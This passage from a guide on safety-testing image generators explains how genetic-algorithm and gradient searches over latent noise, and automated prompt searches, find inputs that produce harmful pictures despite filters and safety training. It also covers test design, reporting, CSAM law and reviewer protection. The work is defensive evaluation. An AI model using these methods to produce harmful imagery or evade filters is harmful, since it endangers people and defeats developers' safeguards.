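Developers can run a latent search on their own models if the models have a suitable starting vector. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can do the same, and the weights of Stable Diffusion and several other generators are public. Someone who downloads the weights can test the generator but not the filters that a company adds to its service.

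Outside testers of a closed model need the developer's help. Without revealing the weights, the developer could provide an interface that accepts a prompt and a latent vector and returns the unfiltered picture. A latent vector for Stable Diffusion is easy to send because it takes only 64 kilobytes at ordinary precision.

A more restricted interface would also work. Every vector in a genetic algorithm comes from random draws that the algorithm copies, mixes and mutates, so the tester could send a list of seeds with instructions for combining them, such as "take the noise from seed 17 and mutate it with seed 52 and b = 0.5". The developer's software would build the vector and could refuse operations that move it off the Gaussian shell, such as plain averaging.

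Either interface could also help someone who wants to produce harmful pictures, so developers have good reason to limit access to approved testers.

### Comparison with gradient search

A tester with access to the full weights can also use gradients, which show how a small change to each latent number would affect the score. The software calculates them by working backwards from the score through the classifier and the denoising steps. For Stable Diffusion, one calculation covers all 16,384 latent numbers, whereas a genetic algorithm gets only one score from each picture.

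This can be a large advantage. In the earlier example, where the score rises in a single direction, one gradient would reveal that direction, so the search could reach the target with a few pictures instead of 500.

Real generators are harder to search with gradients, which can nearly vanish over many denoising steps, as they did in the search for missing objects described earlier. Gradient search also needs a score that changes smoothly, while a genetic algorithm can use scores that have no gradient, such as file size or a person's rating.

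Gradient search also takes more memory and time. Jajal and colleagues found that evolutionary methods used 55% to 76% less GPU memory than a gradient method, and 72% to 80% less time per step for the same number of pictures. The gradient method ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU with 16 pictures at once.

Jajal and colleagues report that their approach gets better results in about 50 steps, while gradient search often needs more than 100, though they expect gradient search to do better in long runs. Comparing step counts is misleading because CoSyNE made 16 pictures in each step, or 800 in total, while the gradient method worked on one picture at a time. The gradient method took 3.5 to 5.5 times as long per picture, so it could take roughly 145 to 230 steps in the time CoSyNE needs for 50. This estimate leaves out the time CoSyNE saves by making pictures in batches.

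In a safety test, the quality of the images found matters as well as the speed of the search. Gradient search is probably more likely than a genetic algorithm to exploit the classifier's errors, so the genetic algorithm can be useful even to a tester who has the weights.

### Harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures

The most relevant prompt-search studies for comparison look for prompts that seem harmless but produce harmful pictures, since an ordinary user might type them.

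In the first round of Adversarial Nibbler, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them made about 1,500 submissions. Quaye and colleagues counted a prompt or picture as safe if at least three of five raters called it safe, and as unsafe otherwise. 71% of the submitted pictures were unsafe, but only about 31% of submissions combined an unsafe picture with a safe prompt. Participants submitted only pictures they had already judged harmful, so these figures don't measure how often the generators fail.

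How often raters agreed with participants depended on the kind of harm. Participants reported sexually explicit imagery in 821 submissions, and at least three raters saw it in 769. They reported stereotypes or bias in 407, but at least three raters saw this in only three submissions.

*From Seed to Harvest* used language models to expand 1,000 Nibbler prompts into 27,650 new ones. Five generators each made one picture per prompt, too few to show how often a particular prompt produces an unsafe one. On average, three classifiers flagged 31%, 36% and 12% of the pictures as unsafe.

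In *ART*, Li, Chen and colleagues automated the search for such prompts. One AI model suggests changes to the prompt based on a picture, and another rewrites it, for 50 rounds. Four text classifiers then check the prompts, and the generator makes five pictures from each prompt that passes. A prompt counts as a success if any of six image classifiers flags any of the five pictures.

By this measure, 56% of all prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 58% on version 2.1 and 63% on Stable Diffusion XL. Ordinary photo captions succeeded 6% of the time on version 1.5, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to the classifiers' sensitivity.

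These success rates don't show how often each prompt produces a flagged picture. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 64% of the prompts that passed the text check succeeded. That could mean that 64% of them always produced a flagged picture and the rest never did, or that every prompt produced one about 19% of the time.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same prompt can give very different pictures with different seeds, and that their system considers only one picture each time it revises a prompt. A prompt that fails 20% of the time will therefore look harmless four times out of five.

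In the September 2026 study, Ma and colleagues also used one AI model to write prompts and another to evaluate the results. They started with 30 harmless prompts in each of 11 categories and ran 20 rounds of revisions, with three pictures per round. They counted a success when the prompt passed a text filter and an image classifier flagged at least one picture as harmful.

Three people also reviewed 220 prompt-picture pairs for each generator. They counted a pair as a success if the prompt looked harmless and the picture was harmful. The table compares their judgments with those of three image classifiers.

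| Generator | Gemma 3 | LLaVA Guard | SafeSearch | Majority of reviewers | All three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, safety-trained | 30.5% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, safety-trained | 32.5% | 23.6% | 0.6% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.8% | 45.4% | 1.7% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 58.7% | 49.6% | 1.2% | 11.0% | 2.0% |

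Gemma 3 also guided the search, so its figures probably include some images that exploit the classifier's errors. SafeSearch's figures are much lower because it covers fewer kinds of harm and flags pictures less readily. The safety-trained models appear to fail about half as often as the others when judged by either Gemma 3 or LLaVA Guard, but the human reviewers found no such difference.

The human and automated figures are not strictly comparable, because the reviewers judged individual pairs, while the automated tests counted a success if any of three pictures was harmful. But the gap is large enough to cast doubt on success rates that rely only on classifiers, including those for ART.

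### What each search measures

The chance that a typical request produces a harmful picture depends on both the prompt and the noise. If w(c) is the share of requests that use prompt c, and p(c) is the base rate for that prompt, the overall rate is

R = Σ w(c) p(c), summed over all prompts.

Prompt search looks for prompts with a high p(c), whereas latent search fixes one prompt and looks for noise that produces a harmful picture, even if p(c) is very low. Neither method measures w(c), which depends on what users type.

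The generator's noise is drawn from a known prior, so a method such as multilevel splitting can estimate p(c). The tester has no such distribution for prompts without records of real requests, because even a natural-looking prompt may be one that nobody will ever type.

Prompt search is usually better at finding common failures, because a small change in wording can greatly change the base rate. Suppose the average score for a prompt is 5 standard deviations below the target, which gives a base rate of one in 3.5 million. If new wording raises the average by 2 standard deviations, the base rate rises to one in 740. Random search then needs about 2,200 pictures, instead of 10 million, for a 95% chance of a hit.

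Latent search is more useful than prompt search when testers care about a particular prompt. A greeting-card company, for example, might use one fixed prompt to generate millions of pictures. The company wouldn't learn how safe that prompt is by finding a different one that often fails.

The two kinds of failure may also need different remedies. If a prompt often produces harmful pictures, the developer can change how the system handles that prompt. Blocking an ordinary prompt that fails once in a million would prevent nearly a million harmless pictures for every harmful one, so checking the finished pictures or retraining the generator would make more sense.

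### Searching prompts and noise together

A genetic algorithm could evolve prompts and latent vectors together, with each candidate containing one of each. But changing the prompt will often affect the score much more than changing the vector. Selection would then favour increasingly explicit prompts, and the results would no longer apply to ordinary requests. A vector that works with one prompt may also fail with another, so swapping prompts between parents could undo earlier progress.

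Searching in two stages avoids these problems. The tester makes a few random pictures for each prompt on a fixed list of ordinary prompts, then runs latent searches on the most promising ones. For example, making ten pictures for each of 1,000 prompts and then running a 1,000-picture latent search on each of the ten best would take 20,000 pictures in total. Running the same latent search on every prompt would take a million.

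Ten pictures are too few to reveal a rare failure, but they may be enough to compare average scores. The average of ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the tester would probably notice if one prompt were 2 standard deviations closer to the target than another. This screening would miss prompts that have ordinary average scores but occasionally produce something harmful, so the tester should also run latent searches on a few randomly chosen prompts.

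## How should such a test be run and reported?

A tester should first try the search on a generator that produces the target output at a known rate, then on one where the rate is unknown. If the search can't find an output that appears once in 10,000 draws, its failure to find a harmful image in another generator is very weak evidence that none exists there. Handwritten digits suit this check because they are harmless, quick to generate and easy for people to judge. The design below is a proposal, not an established protocol.

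### A generator that rarely draws a 7

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, including about 6,300 7s. The tester removes nearly all the 7s and trains a small GAN on the remaining images. Keeping 54 of the 7s makes them about one in 1,000 training images, and keeping five makes them about one in 10,000. The GAN can draw any digit because it takes no label specifying which one to draw, and the search looks for a 7.

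The generator may draw 7s more or less often than they appear in its training images. With only five examples of a 7, it may never draw one. The tester therefore measures the base rate with a million random draws. If the rate is one in 10,000, the sample should contain about a hundred 7s, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. A classifier that mistakes one in 1,000 other digits for a 7 would add about 1,000 false flags, so people need to check the flagged images, which takes about three hours at ten seconds each.

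The same million images provide the random-search baseline. If each run of the genetic algorithm makes 5,000 images, the tester can divide the random images into 200 groups of 5,000 and count how many contain a 7. At a base rate of one in 1,000, more than 99% of groups will contain one, so the genetic algorithm can only show an advantage by finding a 7 sooner. At one in 10,000, about 39% of groups will contain one. Random search would then usually succeed in 13 to 26 of 50 runs, and a genetic algorithm that succeeded in 35 would clearly be better.

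Training is partly random, so 7s may be harder to find in some generators than in others. The tester should therefore repeat the experiment with several generators.

A search that works on a digit GAN may still fail on a large diffusion model, so a second control can use the diffusion model itself, with a harmless detail as the target. For example, the target might be a red clock in pictures generated from the prompt "a kitchen". If one picture in 1,000 has a red clock, a random sample of 100,000 should contain about 100 such pictures. At one second per picture, generating the sample takes about 28 hours.

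### A generator that has never seen a 7

As a control, the tester then removes every 7 from the training images, trains a new generator and repeats the search. Every reported 7 now counts as a false hit. Some may come from classifier errors, while others may be 1s or 9s so badly drawn that the reviewers accept them as 7s.

The blinded review should mix pictures from both generators, so that reviewers judge doubtful 7s from each by the same standard.

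### Decisions to make before the search

Before the run, the tester should write down a definition of the target class, with examples of borderline cases, and set the score threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 after an unsuccessful run would produce more flagged images, and probably a few more accepted ones, even though the generator hadn't changed.

The list of prompts, the number of images per prompt and the number of restarts should also be fixed. The generator's settings, such as how closely it follows the prompt, should be fixed too because they can change the base rate.

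The random-search baseline needs the same prompts, number of images, classifier and review process as the genetic algorithm. Tuning can still make the comparison unfair. If the tester tries ten mutation sizes and reports only the best, the genetic algorithm has had ten times as many chances as random search. The tester can avoid this by tuning on the digit generators or on a separate set of prompts.

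### How far 48,000 images go

Jajal and colleagues' main experiment used 200 prompts, with 16 candidates per step and 15 steps:

200 × 16 × 15 = 48,000 images.

At one second per image, generating the genetic search's 48,000 images takes about 13 hours. A random-search baseline of the same size brings the total to 96,000 images and 27 hours.

For each prompt, however, the budget is only 240 images. Random search has a 21% chance of finding an output that occurs once in 1,000 images, and a 2.4% chance of finding one that occurs once in 10,000. In the earlier example, where the first entry of the latent vector has to pass 5, a genetic algorithm with a population of 16 would typically succeed in about nine steps if the score rose smoothly. If the score stayed flat until the entry reached 4, the algorithm would almost always fail within 240 images.

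The tester could instead divide the 48,000 images among ten prompts. Each would get 4,800 images, enough for three separate runs of 100 steps. This design is better for seeking very rare outputs, while the original is better for identifying which of many prompts fail fairly easily.

The test plan should also budget time for human review. If three people each judge up to five flagged images per prompt from the genetic algorithm and up to five from random search, they make at most 6,000 judgments across 200 prompts. At ten seconds per judgment, that is nearly 17 hours of work in total.

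### What to report

A report should include these results for both the genetic algorithm and the baseline:

- the number of images needed to reach the first confirmed hit
- the share of flagged images that reviewers confirmed
- the number of distinct kinds of hit
- the share of hits whose latent vectors pass the plausibility checks
- an estimate of the base rate, with its uncertainty and the method used
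- the number of runs that found nothing, and any prompts or images that the tester excluded

If a test counts the images needed to reach the first confirmed hit, the search must continue after a false hit. Maryam and colleagues' algorithm stops at the first image the classifier mislabels. If people then reject that image, we don't know how many more images the search would have needed to find a valid one.

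The reported number of images per confirmed hit must also include images from unsuccessful runs. Suppose six of ten runs find a confirmed hit after an average of 1,200 images, and the other four make 5,000 images each without finding one. The ten runs made 27,200 images, or about 4,500 per confirmed hit. Reporting only the 1,200 would make the search look almost four times as efficient as it was.

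Reviewers can count distinct kinds of hit by sorting the confirmed images into groups, using rules set beforehand. Liu and colleagues, for example, distinguish latent vectors that produce distorted pictures from those that produce natural-looking pictures without the requested object. The two kinds may need different fixes, so a single total would leave out useful information.

Liu and colleagues also report how often some of their prompts fail with random latent vectors. The prompt "A photo of a cat tracking bears" produced no cat 96% of the time. Developers learn much more from a rate like this than from a single failed picture.

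### An invented example

The table shows invented results for the digit test. Each column covers 50 runs of up to 5,000 images. In the first two columns, 7s have a base rate of one in 10,000.

| Result (invented) | Genetic algorithm, rare 7s | Random search, rare 7s | Genetic algorithm, no 7s in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a confirmed hit | 38 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Images per success, counting failed runs | 3,500 | 9,800 | 81,000 |
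| Flagged images that reviewers confirmed | 40% | 20% | 1% |
| Distinct styles of 7 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| First hits with a plausible latent vector | 34 of 38 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 3 |

The genetic algorithm succeeded nearly twice as often as random search and needed about a third as many images per success. But it found fewer of the 7 styles, probably because its populations lost diversity. A tester who wanted a full list of the generator's faults might prefer random search.

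The last column shows that the procedure sometimes reports a 7 when the generator was never trained on one. With three false successes in 50 runs, the true rate could be as high as 17%, or about eight runs in 50. Even that rate can't explain the 38 successes in the first column. But if the same search succeeded in only four of 50 runs on a generator with an unknown base rate, all four could easily be false.

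### Scoring the probability estimates

If the tester uses multilevel splitting to estimate base rates, the digit generators show how accurate the estimates are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a penalty for errors that also works when an estimate is zero. If the true rate is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

B(q | p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p.

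The number α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is about 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. A larger α increases the relative penalty for underestimates. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero.

Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, α is 2 and ε is one in ten million. The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.6 for one ten times too low, and 993 for an estimate of zero. These settings suit a safety test in which missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm. The tester should choose α before seeing the results, because the choice can change which method appears best.

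### Images that testers may not make

For some kinds of harm, making the test images is itself a crime. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. A tester without explicit legal authority should not search for it, and should get legal advice before any test that could produce it by accident.

In the UK, creating or possessing child sexual abuse images is illegal even if they are AI-generated and show no real child. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that developers and child protection groups therefore can't test directly whether a model will produce them. Most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods" instead.

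The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to create a defence for authorised testers. It covers testing whether a technology "may be used to create" prohibited material, which would include a latent-space search. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge a fee for it and withdraw it. The defence can also extend beyond offences involving children to others, including possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults.

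This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it has no practical effect until ministers make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers do not appear to have made any by early December 2026, so testers should assume the defence is not yet available. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill*, the government left the details to regulations so it could work out the technical conditions and update authorisations quickly. Testers who break the conditions could face a fine.

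Few organisations are likely to qualify. AISI expects only a small number of authorisations, and the government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that it targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. But the definition of a tool includes programs and "information in electronic form", so the offence might cover a search program aimed at this material or a saved list of latent vectors that produce it.

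Testers in the United States face similar limits. TechTarget reports that they must use proxies or text descriptions because creating the images is illegal. A recent court ruling does little to change this. The defendant in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* was accused of using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children who did not exist. On 25 August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld, on free-speech grounds, the dismissal of the charge of possessing the images at home, but the charges of producing and distributing them remain.

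The ruling therefore gives companies no general permission to generate such images for testing. It also concerned images that the government conceded showed no real child, and a tester can't be sure beforehand that a generated face won't resemble a real child's. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. Gullon-Scott (2026) points out in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that UK law gives no comparable right to possess the images at home.

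### Testing with proxies

A proxy is a lawful target that shares some relevant feature with the illegal one. For example, a tester could train a generator on digits in several colours but leave out red 7s, then search for a red 7. This would show whether the search can find a combination that the generator never saw when it had seen both parts separately. Such combinations matter for real generators too. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI commits to keeping images of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data, presumably to stop its models from learning to combine them.

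A proxy target, such as a red 7, can be used to test the search method, but not to estimate how often the generator makes illegal images. A generator that never draws a red 7 might still make them.

Published guidance covers the wider testing and reporting process. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, discusses assessing models and reporting abuse images. In December 2025, Thorn and AISI released a protocol for developers and for the websites that host models. Stability AI commits to working with law enforcement where possible to test models legally and safely before hosting them.

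A search with a lawful target can still produce an illegal picture by accident. Someone testing for adult nudity should exclude prompts that mention children or leave people's ages unclear. An automatic filter adds some protection, but AISI lists reliable detection of abuse images in model outputs as an unsolved problem. Testers should therefore specify in the plan who will stop the search if such an image appears and how that person will report it.

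### Protecting reviewers

A genetic algorithm can expose reviewers to far more disturbing material than random sampling does. If one picture in 1,000 is violent, a reviewer will probably see at most one violent picture in a random sample of 500, but may see hundreds in 500 pictures from a successful search.

The UK's conditions for authorised testing are not yet available, but AISI says they will protect researchers' wellbeing. In the meantime, a sensible plan would limit session length, offer counselling, and use volunteers who know what they may see and can stop at any time without giving a reason.

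The design of the test can also reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing pictures. If a run ends with 90 nearly identical violent pictures, reviewers need to see only one or two. They can start with small, blurred or black-and-white versions and enlarge a picture only when necessary. Blurring may cause mistakes, so the tester should measure reviewers' accuracy on known examples shown the same way.

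Testing the method on images of digits first helps because the tester can fix faults in the search before anyone has to look at a harmful picture.

### Storing the results

A latent vector needs the same protection as the picture it produces. With a deterministic generator, anyone who has the vector, the prompt, the model and its settings can make the picture again, so deleting the image file is not enough. In software that accepts seeds, a single integer may be enough in place of the vector.

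If the material is lawful but harmful, the tester should encrypt the pictures and vectors, limit and record access, and set a deletion date. The public report can include the summary figures and the code for the digit experiments but leave out the successful prompts and vectors. The tester can send those privately to the developer, who needs them to fix the fault.

Testers need separate legal advice about images that may be illegal, because keeping them as evidence or sending them to a colleague for a second opinion may itself be an offence. According to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament, an earlier version of the UK testing clause expressly covered keeping information from tests. The final Act does not mention this directly, so the regulations may have to specify what authorised testers can keep and for how long.
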